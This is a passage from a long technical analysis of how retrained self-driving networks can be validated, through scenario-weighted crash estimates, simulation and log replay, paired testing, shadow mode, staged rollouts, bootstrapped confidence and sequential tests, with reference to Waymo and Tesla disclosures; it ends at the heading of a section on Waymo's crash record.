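If a new version passes every scenario that an earlier version failed, the known failures have not returned, at least in simulation. That is useful, but it does not show how often the new version will crash. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that even complete coverage of a list of scenarios gives no estimate of the remaining risk. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults could greatly improve a test score while barely changing safety.

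An estimate of the crash rate has to weight each class of scenario by how often it occurs:

R = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ,

where wᵢ is the number of encounters with class i per million miles and θᵢ is the chance of a crash in one encounter. Zhao and colleagues use the same sum with shares of all scenarios as weights, which gives the chance of failure in a random scenario.

The weights can reverse a verdict. In this hypothetical suite, each class has 500 scenarios:

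| Scenario class | Encounters per million miles | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Crashes per million miles, old | Crashes per million miles, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in sharply | 50 | 5 | 15 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 5 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Driver runs a red light | 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Total | 56 | 155 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.87 |

The new version fails a third fewer scenarios than the old one, but its estimated crash rate is more than 50% higher because it handles the most common conflict worse.

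Scenarios that an algorithm has designed to be hard are even less like ordinary traffic. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian to walk in ways that brought a car unsafely close, then calculated the share of scenarios the car passed. That share depends on how long the pedestrian trains, since later scenarios are harder, and it cannot be used as a failure rate on the road.

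Waymo treats the two claims separately. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists collision avoidance testing and predicted collision risk as two of the company's release criteria. For collision avoidance, Waymo still scores groups of scenarios against a reference driver. The suite that Kusano and colleagues describe has no frequency weights, and they do not use it to estimate a crash rate. For predicted risk, Waymo uses real and simulated events to estimate collisions per million miles at each severity level, then compares these rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases.

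These calculations can include data from earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". Whether earlier data remain relevant is the point in dispute for a retrained network, and Favarò and colleagues publish neither a test for relevance nor the numerical targets that a release must meet. Waymo says the industry has no agreed way to show that a system is ready.

### Four sources of error

An estimated crash rate can differ from the true one for four reasons. Hats mark estimates, and sᵢ is the crash chance that unlimited simulation would give for class i:

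- Engineers may misjudge how often each class occurs. This contributes Σ(ŵᵢ − wᵢ)θ̂ᵢ.
- They run a limited number of scenarios, which contributes Σwᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − sᵢ).
- The simulator may be wrong, which contributes Σwᵢ(sᵢ − θᵢ).
- The suite may lack some scenarios altogether. The estimate is then too low by w₀θ₀, where w₀ is the frequency of the missing scenarios and θ₀ is the crash chance in them.

Running more simulations from the same suite reduces only the sampling error. In the table, 15 failures in 500 cut-ins are consistent with a failure share of about 1.7% to 4.9%, so this class could contribute between 0.8 and 2.5 crashes per million miles. Ten times as many runs would narrow that range considerably, but they would not correct a wrong estimate of how often a scenario occurs or add a scenario the suite lacks.

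### Scenarios that the suite leaves out

Waymo checked its own test suite against 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which a test driver had taken over and the vehicle was responding to someone else's action. The suite did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events.

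Later driving can show whether the additions closed the gap. If the next 300 such events all matched the suite, the zero-event bound would put the missing share below 1%. Even a share that small could matter, because the missing situations may be the ones the network handles worst. If a version crashed in one in 1,000 of the conflicts the suite covers and in one in ten of the missing 1%, about half of all crashes would happen in the missing ones.

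A broader check is to compare the suite's mix of conditions with real traffic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, do this with the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |share of category i in the suite − share in traffic|.

A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Nobody knows the traffic mix exactly, so the method combines observations with prior beliefs of varying strength and gives a range of distances.

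Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example suite of 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories, such as bad weather on an urban road at night in heavy traffic. The suite deliberately includes extra scenarios with difficult conditions, yet its reported distance from real traffic is only 0.001 to 0.005. This close match appears to be an artefact, because the figures follow the pattern expected if the calculation used the suite's own counts as its observations of traffic. The suite's distance is about 0.11 when measured directly against the traffic mix that the example starts from. The researchers caution that a suite and an estimate of traffic often come from the same limited data, which can hide gaps that both share.

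Even if the distance were truly small, the suite could miss rare crashes. A distance of 0.002 could mean that the suite lacks one category of scenario that makes up 0.2% of traffic. If the new version crashed in one in 100 of those scenarios, that category would add two crashes per 100,000 scenarios overall, and the suite would detect none of them.

Failures can also lie between two conditions that a version passes. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied this with four small end-to-end networks that steered a simulated car at a constant 20 miles an hour. They took a clear image and, for example, a foggy image from the same position, and defined every blend of the two:

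x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

They then used bound propagation, which uses the network's weights to calculate limits that its output cannot exceed for any input in a given range. One calculation covers every value of s, so it can catch a network that steers well in clear air and in full fog but badly in partial fog. Ghalan and colleagues found that a network could pass a check of only the two end conditions even when its worst case lay between them, though they call their evidence of actual failures there preliminary.

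After retraining, the old guarantee no longer holds, but developers can repeat the calculation on the new weights using the same images, without driving again. On one road, the calculation for 133 positions took minutes on a single graphics processor. But the networks were tiny compared with commercial ones, and a blend of a clear image and a foggy one is not the same as an image of light fog.

### When the new version leaves the recorded path

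The simplest way to use a log is to feed the recorded sensor data to the new version and see what path it proposes. The new version's decisions cannot affect the recording, so the test is valid only while the new version would do what the old one did. Once it would act differently, the rest of the recording shows a drive that would not have happened.

A replayed log can become invalid within seconds if the new version drives differently from the old one. For example, the old version may have held a steady speed with another car 12 metres behind. If the new version detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, then after three seconds it should be 9 metres behind the position from which the camera recorded the scene, so the recorded images no longer match what its camera would see. If a simulator moves the vehicle but leaves the other car on its recorded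 path, that car hits it from behind after about three and a half seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down.

Replay is still useful for finding where two versions differ. If the new version's path stays within a few centimetres of the old one's on 97% of logged miles, the old outcomes are good predictions for those miles, and developers can focus on the other 3%. But a small difference can grow if the vehicle acts on it, so developers also need to test the few-centimetre tolerance. Running the new version in shadow mode gives the same comparison on live traffic.

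Closed-loop simulation deals with the differing miles by recalculating what the sensors would record and how other people would respond, so its results depend on a model of human behaviour. In its 2020 account, Waymo acknowledged a fair degree of uncertainty in predicting human responses, and more for pedestrians and cyclists. The collision avoidance tests remove part of this problem by leaving out secondary crashes, in which a vehicle outside the original conflict hits Waymo's vehicle after it has braked or swerved. A retrained network that swerves too readily into the next lane could therefore do well in those tests but cause crashes in that lane.

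Developers check a simulator by comparing it with reality. Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins, and requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check and illustrate it with an invented case. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the figure to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

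The tolerance here is more than half the rate itself, so the check is loose even for events as common as near misses. 500 road scenarios would probably contain no crashes, and a simulator that never produced one would then agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognize this and call for additional evidence about the simulator's physics and the quality of its development. A simulator that reproduces the old version well may also be less accurate in situations that only the retrained version gets into.

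### Running both versions through the same scenarios

Developers can learn more from a limited number of runs by testing the old and retrained networks on identical scenarios. If each network were tested on a different random set, one might get an easier set, which would distort the comparison.

In a hypothetical test, the old version fails 2.0% of scenarios and the new one 1.5%. Both fail in 1.3% of scenarios, retraining repairs another 0.7%, and regressions (the negative flips of the retraining experiments) make up 0.2%. The number of scenarios needed to show the improvement, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it, is

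n ≈ 6.18 V / 0.005²,

where 0.005 is the difference between the failure rates and V measures the random variation. With separate sets, V is the sum of the two versions' variances:

V = 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0344.

With the same set, only scenarios whose result changed contribute:

V = 0.007 + 0.002 − 0.005² ≈ 0.0090.

| Design | Runs of the old version | Runs of the new version | Total |
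|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random sets | 8,500 | 8,500 | 17,000 |
| The same set for both | 2,220 | 2,220 | 4,440 |
| The same set, with the old results already stored | 0 | 2,220 | 2,220 |

Pairing cuts the number of runs by almost three quarters, and reusing stored results halves what remains. The developer would also find about four regressions to examine individually. Stored results are only comparable if the simulator has not changed since they were recorded and repeated runs of one version rarely give different results. Pairing reduces the number of runs because the two versions' failures overlap. If retraining changed the network so much that the failures were unrelated, pairing would save almost nothing.

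### Adding the simulated change to the old record

A related technique, the control variate, uses a long record of the old version to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Let a and b be the failure rates of the old and new versions in the sample, and let A be the old version's failure rate over a much larger set of scenarios. The corrected estimate for the new version is

b − β(a − A).

If the old version failed more often in the sample than it usually does, the sample was probably hard, and the formula lowers the new version's estimate. The best value of β is the covariance of the two versions' results divided by the variance of the old version's results. With the failure rates in the paired example, β is about 0.65. With this adjustment, estimating the new version's rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 6,300 scenarios instead of 14,200.

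With β set to 1 and A taken from real roads, the formula adds a simulated change to the old mileage record:

new rate on the road ≈ old rate on the road + (new rate in simulation − old rate in simulation).

If the old version had 2.0 crashes per million miles on the road and 1.6 in simulation, and the new version has 1.2 in simulation, the estimate for the new version on the road is 1.6. The formula adds the 0.4 crashes per million miles that the simulator missed for the old version, on the assumption that it misses the same number for the new one. If it instead misses the same proportion, the estimate is 1.5. Both estimates use the old version's road miles, which the strict reset argument does not allow. Their weak point is the assumption that the simulator is equally wrong about both versions.

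A change in the simulated death rate is very hard to measure. Showing that retraining adds no more than one death per 100 million miles takes 300 million simulated miles without a new kind of fatal crash, or two months at 5 million miles a day. The miles would also have to be varied. Waymo had recorded about 20 million self-driving miles by 2020, and replaying them 15 times would not give 300 million independent miles, because the replays would still lack any rare situation that wasn't in the recordings.

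### Reweighting old logs

Developers can reweight logs when the traffic changes but the driving stays the same. Waymo found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as around Chandler. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 suburban scenarios, 20 contain such crowds. To represent a city where crowds appear in 10% of scenarios, each of the 20 must count 50 times. The reweighted set has the right mix, but only as much statistical value as about 1,700 scenarios drawn from the city itself, because 10% of its weight comes from just 20 scenarios.

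Reweighting does not work nearly as well when the driving changes. In principle, developers could give more weight to logs in which the old version acted as the new one would. At each moment, they would multiply a log's weight by the new version's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old version's. But if the old version never took an action that the new one takes, the logs don't show what would have happened next, and reweighting can't fix that. Many driving networks always choose the same action in the same situation, so their logs lack this information wherever the two versions differ. If the networks choose at random, a handful of logs would dominate the estimate because small differences compound. Over 20 seconds with ten decisions a second, a ratio of just 1.05 at each step multiplies to about 17,000.

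Developers can still use old failures to choose new tests. They might run ten times as many scenarios of the types that the old version handled badly, and give each result a tenth of the weight. The estimate stays unbiased if every other type still has some chance of being selected. Otherwise, the tests would miss any regression in situations that the old version handled well.

### Reusing the search for failures

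Some test programs search for failures by controlling the other road users. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) studied how to avoid restarting that search after every update. In their driving experiment, an adversary controlled a pedestrian and learned by trial and error how to cause a collision, receiving a small bonus for plausible behaviour. They tested ten versions of the car, with the blind spot shrinking from 30 degrees in the first to 6 in the last.

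For each version, their method combined what earlier adversaries had learned with a new adversary trained from scratch, and learned which to rely on in each situation. In some cases this reduced the training needed by more than a factor of ten. Retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary usually worked worse than starting from scratch.

The savings may be smaller for a retrained network, because the car in this experiment followed written rules and each version's failures resembled those of the one before. Corso and Kochenderfer also tried cars with blind spots in different places. Earlier solutions applied less directly to those cars, so the researchers had to add a step that translated old knowledge to the new case. Above all, the adversary is designed to find a failure, so if it finds none, developers have some reassurance but no crash rate.

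A more recent method, *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), trains a second model on one vehicle's test results to predict that vehicle's risk in untested scenarios. Before applying the predictions to a retrained version, developers would have to check them against new runs, especially in scenarios that the old version passed.

### When the suite becomes a training target

If a company uses one suite to choose every release, the scores will eventually overstate safety. Engineers may train on the scenarios or on close copies of them. Even if they never do, choosing the best of many candidates favours those that scored well by luck. If 20 candidates would each fail 2% of scenarios in the long run, each should fail about 40 in a suite of 2,000. If their failures are unrelated, the best of the 20 will fail only about 28, an apparent failure rate of 1.4%. The effect is smaller when the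 candidates fail many of the same scenarios, as retrained networks tend to do.

Waymo's suite is open to this objection because the company can also use it to test individual software changes before picking a release candidate. Kusano and colleagues have a good reason for keeping a finite set of scenarios, since releases are hard to compare if the test changes every time. Favarò and colleagues also describe a "hillclimbing report" of measures that developers try to improve from one release to the next. They say the report only supplements the formal criteria and that developers do not use the measures as a formal training objective. But repeatedly choosing versions by a measure can still favour those that happen to score well on it.

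A version that has overfitted and effectively memorized a scenario still handles that scenario, so its pass is still evidence that the known failure has not returned. But the pass is much weaker evidence about similar situations, such as the same junction with a taller van blocking the view.

The usual remedy is to have a separate team hold some scenarios back and show developers only the overall result for the final candidate. If the candidate passes 3,000 held-out scenarios drawn at random from real traffic, the zero-event bound on its failure rate in that kind of traffic is one in 1,000. Variations of the same original event, such as a near miss, must stay in the same set because they are not independent tests. Once engineers learn why the candidate failed a held-out scenario and fix the fault, the team has to move that scenario to the open suite and replace it. Releasing every six weeks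 can use up a held-out set quickly.

New driving can supply the replacements. One practitioner interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, described continually adding scenarios from road data and generators. The study also found that practitioners lack reliable ways to tell whether a collection is comprehensive and realistic enough. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) uses distances between scenarios to measure how varied a generated set is. This can reveal that a refreshed set is mostly near-copies, but a varied set may still have the wrong mix of scenarios for estimating a crash rate.

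Developers can refresh the suite and still compare releases by running the old version on the new scenarios too. If those scenarios come from the old version's recent failures, almost any retrained network will look better, because the scenarios were chosen because the old version failed them. A random sample of recent driving gives a fairer comparison, although most of it will be uneventful and both versions will usually pass.

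## What a staged rollout can show about a new version

Simulation and replay test a new version only on traffic that somebody has already recorded or imagined. To learn how it handles anything else, developers have to put it on the road, usually in steps. They may run it in shadow mode, then let it drive with a human supervisor, and then begin a staged rollout, in which they release it to a small part of the fleet and expand the release as safe miles accumulate. Each step shows developers more about how the version drives, but it also exposes more people to the version's mistakes.

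### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version runs in a vehicle on live sensor data while a person or the old version drives. Developers record what the new version would have done and compare it with what the driver did. They can learn how often the two disagree, whether the new network overlooks objects, and whether it runs fast enough on the vehicle's own computer. False alarms are easy to spot, because if the new version would have braked hard and the driver carried on safely, the braking would almost certainly have been unnecessary.

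As in log replay, however, the vehicle never carries out the new version's decisions, so shadow mode can't show their consequences. Suppose the new network steers slightly too far left, enough to make the vehicle drift 5 centimetres a second. The driver keeps the vehicle centred in its lane, so each path the network proposes looks nearly right. If the network were in control, the vehicle would be half a metre off centre after ten seconds unless the network corrected the drift, and shadow mode can't show whether it would. Similarly, a practitioner quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) said that tests without feedback make it hard to measure how perception errors affect downstream modules.

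Shadow mode also needs spare computing power. Giaimo and Berger (2017), in *Design Criteria to Architect Continuous Experimentation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, pointed out that manufacturers usually install "just enough" computing power, which leaves little for extra software. If the current driving network uses all of the vehicle's computing power, a new version of the same size cannot run alongside it.

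### Supervised driving

In the next stage, the new version drives while a person watches and can take over. Its actions now affect what happens next, at least until the person intervenes. But the crash record reflects the skill of both the network and the person, just as it reflects both the network and the checker when an automatic checker is the backup.

Suppose the old version gets into a dangerous situation every 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses one in 100, which gives a crash every 100,000 miles. The retrained version gets into one every 10,000 miles, but because it needs help so rarely, the supervisor's attention drifts and they miss one in ten. The crash rate stays the same, although the network gets into dangerous situations a tenth as often. A more attentive supervisor could hide a regression in the same way.

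Developers therefore count interventions as well as crashes. The count depends on when supervisors choose to step in and where they use the system. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, and the person at the wheel remains responsible at all times, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out. If an owner switches it off in difficult traffic, its record excludes those harder miles.

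Interventions are also hard to convert into crashes. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Tesla's claim that a new vision encoder in version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla has not published the rate itself, but Faisal cites Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles between interventions. By RAND's figures for 2013, human drivers in the United States had one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. If the estimate is right, version 15 could match that rate without a supervisor only if no more than one in 26 of those critical situations led to an injury. The intervention count doesn't show what that share would be.

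### From part of the fleet to all of it

The developer first sees the full consequences of the new version's decisions when a small share of the fleet runs it without a supervisor. Software companies call such a trial a canary test. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe Netflix's canary tests in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. Netflix randomly assigns some users to the new software and others to a copy of the old, then compares the two groups over the same period.

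A fleet operator could assign the new version to vehicles at random, so that rain or a holiday weekend would affect vehicles on the old and new versions about equally. If it instead gives the new version to vehicles in quiet suburbs, or to those that carry only employees, it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the roads or passengers.

Sanghi (2026), an engineer at the autonomous-vehicle company Cyngn, recommends "health gates" in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*. These are limits, for example on computing delays and restarts, that one group of vehicles must stay within before the next group gets the update. An update may work correctly but run too slowly on some hardware, causing brief dropouts that look random across a whole fleet but stand out in a small group. Health gates can catch such faults because the faults happen often, but they are much less likely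 to catch a mistake that the network makes once in a million miles.

When Waymo decides on a release, it also sets a maximum mileage for the fleet and divides it among cities, according to Favarò and colleagues. A mileage cap limits the harm if the developer has misjudged a version's safety. Even at ten times the human fatality rate, a version would cause an average of only 0.11 deaths in its first million miles, so those miles would probably not reveal the problem.

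A full release accumulates miles fastest and reaches the rarest situations, but it leaves no vehicles on the old version for comparison. The operator could keep some vehicles on the old version, but they would still have the faults that the new one corrects.

### How far safe miles let a release widen

Operators commonly use safe miles at one stage to justify expanding in the next. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, gave this practice a mathematical basis for aircraft. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may mean 100 million flights or more, but there might be only a thousand test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues argued that certifiers initially need confidence only for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Certifiers can then "bootstrap"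 their way forward, using each safe period to support confidence in the next one with a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, applied the idea to self-driving vehicles. Let P be the assessor's prior probability that a version has no fault that could cause an event. If it does have one, it causes an event with some unknown probability q per mile. After T safe miles, the chance that the next kT miles will also be safe is

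[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x], where x = (1 − q)^T.

Here x is the chance that a faulty version would have driven the miles so far without an event. The model uses whichever x gives the lowest result. A very dangerous version would probably have had an event already, and a slightly dangerous one will probably complete the next stage without one, so a moderately dangerous version gives the lowest result.

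Suppose the new version has a 90% chance of being fault-free before the rollout (P = 0.9), and the future driving is five times the T miles in the rollout (k = 5). The overall risk is highest if a faulty version has a 69% chance of driving T miles without an event (x = 0.69). In that case, T safe miles reduce the chance that the version is faulty from 10% to 7.1%. A faulty version would have an 84% chance of an event in the next 5T miles, so the overall risk is 6%. Bishop and colleagues treat the remaining 94% as roughly 95% and call 5T the confidence horizon, the amount of future driving that the record supports. Requiring exactly 95% shortens the horizon to 3.1T.

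With a fleet of constant size, the same factor applies to time. Two safe months support confidence in the next ten. If the fleet is growing, it uses up the horizon sooner. When vehicles join at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so after a time t the horizon h satisfies

(t + h)² = (1 + k)t², which gives h = (√(1 + k) − 1)t.

For k = 5, h is 1.45t, so one safe year supports a horizon of almost another year and a half. The table gives horizons at 95% confidence. The 0.90 row comes from the formula above, and the other rows come from Bishop and colleagues.

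| Prior probability of no fault | Future miles supported, as a multiple of past miles | Future time supported, linear fleet growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 times the past |
| 0.90 | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Faster growth shortens the horizon further. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer doubles production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8. If a fleet keeps doubling at regular intervals, the horizon stops growing. With P = 0.9, it stays at about two doubling times, however long the safe record becomes.

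This model's result depends mostly on the prior belief. If an assessor starts out considering every event rate equally likely, the chance that the next m miles are safe after n safe miles is n/(n + m). The assessor can therefore be 95% confident of only n/19 more safe miles.

Bishop and colleagues accept that a complex system based on machine learning is unlikely to be free of faults. They consider it plausible to believe that a simple safety monitor is, especially on a vehicle in a mine or factory. For other systems, they suggest the weaker belief that the event rate is below a very low bound. A rate of one death per billion miles adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk over 24 million miles, which is acceptable in the model, but 19 points over 208 million. The approach therefore suits deaths over short periods, but not minor crashes, which even a good system will have. A single event also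 disproves the assumption that the version has no fault, and the model includes no method for restoring confidence afterwards.

### When every retraining resets the record

The calculation assumes stationarity, which Bishop and colleagues say would hold only between upgrades for consumer vehicles at the present stage of development. They would still count the earlier miles if the developer could convincingly show that an upgrade did not reduce safety (a no-worse claim). Otherwise each retraining resets T to zero, and with P = 0.9 the worst-case confidence is 90% for any future distance.

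The hypothetical fleet from the earlier calculation drives 4 million miles a week and changes versions every six weeks. If the whole fleet switched at once, it would take ten safe days for confidence in the rest of the six weeks to reach 95%. A staged rollout exposes fewer people at first but takes longer:

1. For two weeks, 5% of the fleet drives the new version. If its 400,000 miles are safe, they support another 1.25 million.
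2. In the third week, 31% of the fleet can drive it, which uses up those 1.25 million miles. The total of 1.65 million supports another 5.2 million.
3. From the fourth week, the whole fleet can drive it, with a review after nine days.

The new version would reach full release halfway through its life. If the previous version's 24 million safe miles counted in full, they alone would support another 75 million miles, enough for an immediate full release.

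The resets have a larger effect over a year. An unchanged version with P = 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of never causing an event, however far it drives. If a fleet uses nine versions in a year, each with an independent 90% chance of having no fault, it is guaranteed only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of an event-free year. The engineers would also have to justify the 90% figure separately for each version.

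### How large a regression a rollout can detect

A rollout should also reveal a bad update quickly. Suppose the developer knows the old event rate and raises an alarm if the new version has more events than the old rate would produce 95% of the time. Let m be the number of events expected at the old rate. If the true rate has doubled, the average count is 2m, and an 80% chance of an alarm requires approximately

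2m − 0.84√(2m) = m + 1.645√m, which gives m ≈ 8.

This approximation treats the count as a smooth bell curve. The exact calculation for whole events gives m = 9.06, with an alarm at 15 events. With m = 8, the chance of detecting a doubling is only 73%. The table uses the exact figure for the hypothetical fleet.

| Old event rate | Miles to detect a doubling | With 5% of the fleet | With the whole fleet |
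|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 9,100 | 8 hours | 23 minutes |
| One per 100,000 miles | 906,000 | 4.5 weeks | 1.6 days |
| One per million miles | 9.1 million | 45 weeks | 16 days |
| One per 100 million miles | 906 million | 87 years | 4.4 years |

With 5% of the fleet running the new version, the operator could detect a doubling in hard braking within a day, but would replace the version long before it could detect a doubling in events that happen once per million miles. Even if the whole fleet ran the version for all six weeks, a fatality rate twice that of human drivers would have only about a 10% chance of triggering the alarm.

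The mileage needed to detect a regression depends as much on its size as on how rare the event is. If an event normally happens once per million miles, a tenfold increase in its rate takes only 300,000 miles to detect, because two events in that distance are enough to raise an alarm. A 20% increase takes about 165 million miles.

These figures assume that the developer knows the old version's rate under current conditions. If it has to measure that rate in a second group of equal size, each group needs about 18 expected events. If the new version runs on a tenth of the fleet and the old one on the rest, the new version needs only about an eighth more miles than if the old rate were known. Testing the new version on a small random share of the fleet is therefore efficient but slow.

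The same limits apply to real fleets. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week. At that volume, detecting a doubling of a fault that affects one trip in 10,000 would take about a day and a half if the whole service ran the new version, and four weeks if 5% of it did. Electrek put Waymo's total at nearly 200 million miles in February 2026, and Waymo (2026) gave 270 million in September, which implies a little over 2 million miles a week. At that pace, even with the whole fleet on the new version, it would take about a month to detect a doubling in the rate of an event that happens once per million miles, and about seven years to detect a doubling from the human fatality rate.

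Releases can come much faster. On 27 August 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) gave 14.3.7 as the latest version of Tesla's software. By some point in October, Tesla was sending out 14.3.13. If it released every number in between, it issued six updates in at most about nine weeks.

### Checking the data as they arrive

The calculation above is valid only if developers test the data once, after a mileage fixed in advance. But developers want to check every day so they can stop a dangerous rollout early, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. With a standard test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Lindon and colleagues saw Netflix developers repeatedly make the mistake of using a standard test for multiple checks.

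The opposite mistake, extending a road test after a disappointing result, is more dangerous. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that it gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks. The classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares how well two hypotheses explain the data so far. If n events have occurred where the old rate would have produced m, the record is

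2ⁿe^(−m)

times as likely under a doubled rate as under the old one. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the developer stops the rollout when this ratio reaches 16 and clears the version for the next stage when it falls to 0.21. In terms of events:

- stop if n is at least 4 + 1.44m;
- clear the version if m is at least 1.56 + 0.69n;
- otherwise, keep driving.

For an event that happens once per million miles, the developer could clear a version after 1.56 million miles without an event, and each event would add about 690,000 miles to that requirement. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 5 million miles if the rate has doubled and 4.4 million if it is unchanged, compared with 9.1 million for the single test. If the rate has doubled, the test still has a 20% chance of clearing the version, and that chance is higher for smaller increases.

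Betschinske and colleagues find that Wald's method helps less when the aim is to prove that a system meets a safety requirement. If the test may pass an inadequate system only 1% of the time, the method can shorten the minimum event-free distance only if it also fails good systems more than about 92% of the time. They see its main advantage as letting a test continue after an event, when a conventional test would have to start again.

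At Netflix, sequential tests detected one fault in 11 seconds and another in 65, where the earlier method would have taken at least half an hour. Netflix has a constant stream of events to count, but a fleet may wait weeks for a crash, and conditions can change during that time. Lindon and colleagues suggest that for slow counts it may be better to compare each group's share of the events, as *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) does. If the new version drives 10% of the miles, it should have 10% of the events when the two versions are equally safe and 18% when its event rate is twice as high. Snow may raise the total, but it doesn't change the expected shares if both groups drive in it equally and it multiplies both versions' event rates by the same factor.

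### Positive trust balance

Developers are supposed to establish that a version is safe before deploying it, but only large-scale deployment can supply enough miles to do so. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes accepting less confidence at release in exchange for stricter obligations afterwards. The developer must have evidence for expecting acceptable safety, based on rigorous engineering and as much testing as is practicable. It must then monitor the vehicles closely, correct problems before they cause serious crashes, and maintain a strong safety culture.

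One example of a testing programme has 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. It would still miss some dangerous situations. Suppose there are 50 kinds, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. About 45 of them would be missing from the recordings, and on average one of those 45 would occur every 22 million miles.

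Koopman and Wagner note that a developer probably couldn't afford to repeat a full road-testing programme before every software update. Developers instead rely on warning signs such as near misses. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as fatal crashes, a developer can detect a doubling in the near-miss rate after less than a million miles, while detecting a doubling in the fatal crash rate would take 906 million. But retraining can change the ratio of near misses to fatal crashes. If a new version has half as many near-miss situations but each is three times as likely to end in a death, the death rate rises by 50% even though the near-miss count falls.

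The approach reasonably describes what developers have to do, but it sets no limit on the uncertainty they may accept at release and gives no rule for stopping a rollout. Frequent retraining also weakens the feedback it depends on, because a version may be replaced before a rare crash reveals its fault. Koopman and Wagner do warn developers against lowering their initial safety goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs.

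### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo write that each release follows a rollout plan specified in advance, with extra monitoring at the start to check whether the version performs as predicted. A safety board approves the deployment's scale, its division of miles among cities and its phase-in plan. Single events have blocked a deployment or restricted an active one. Favarò and colleagues don't say how long a rollout lasts, how many miles a stage requires or how many events would stop the rollout.

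More is publicly known about how Waymo introduces larger changes. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that employees and their guests took freeway rides for more than a year before the company offered them to the public. Employees were the first to ride with its sixth-generation system, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US*. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo began with a specialist on board in another new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. These stages apply to new roads and vehicles, so they don't show how Waymo releases an ordinary retrained version.

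Researchers have had to piece together the decision points themselves. *In the Driver's Seat* proposes a six-stage testing framework with "evidence gates" derived from practices at several companies, but no single participant described the whole process.

Tesla began sending version 15 to a first wave of customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wider release in December, according to Faisal. The release notes say that the update improves every part of the end-to-end driving network, so a retrained system is replacing an older one. The announcement, as Faisal reports it, includes no required mileage or stopping rule. Tesla also plans to introduce unsupervised driving in stages by place. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that customers' cars will first drive unsupervised as part of the company's small robotaxi fleet, within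 its mapped service areas.

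## What fleet records and failed updates show

After a full release, the operator adds every mile a version drives to crash statistics that also include its predecessors' miles. This pooled record is usually the largest body of evidence about a driving system. Recall reports and official investigations cover far fewer events but in more detail, and a few identify the update that caused a fault or failed to fix it.

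### Waymo's crash record

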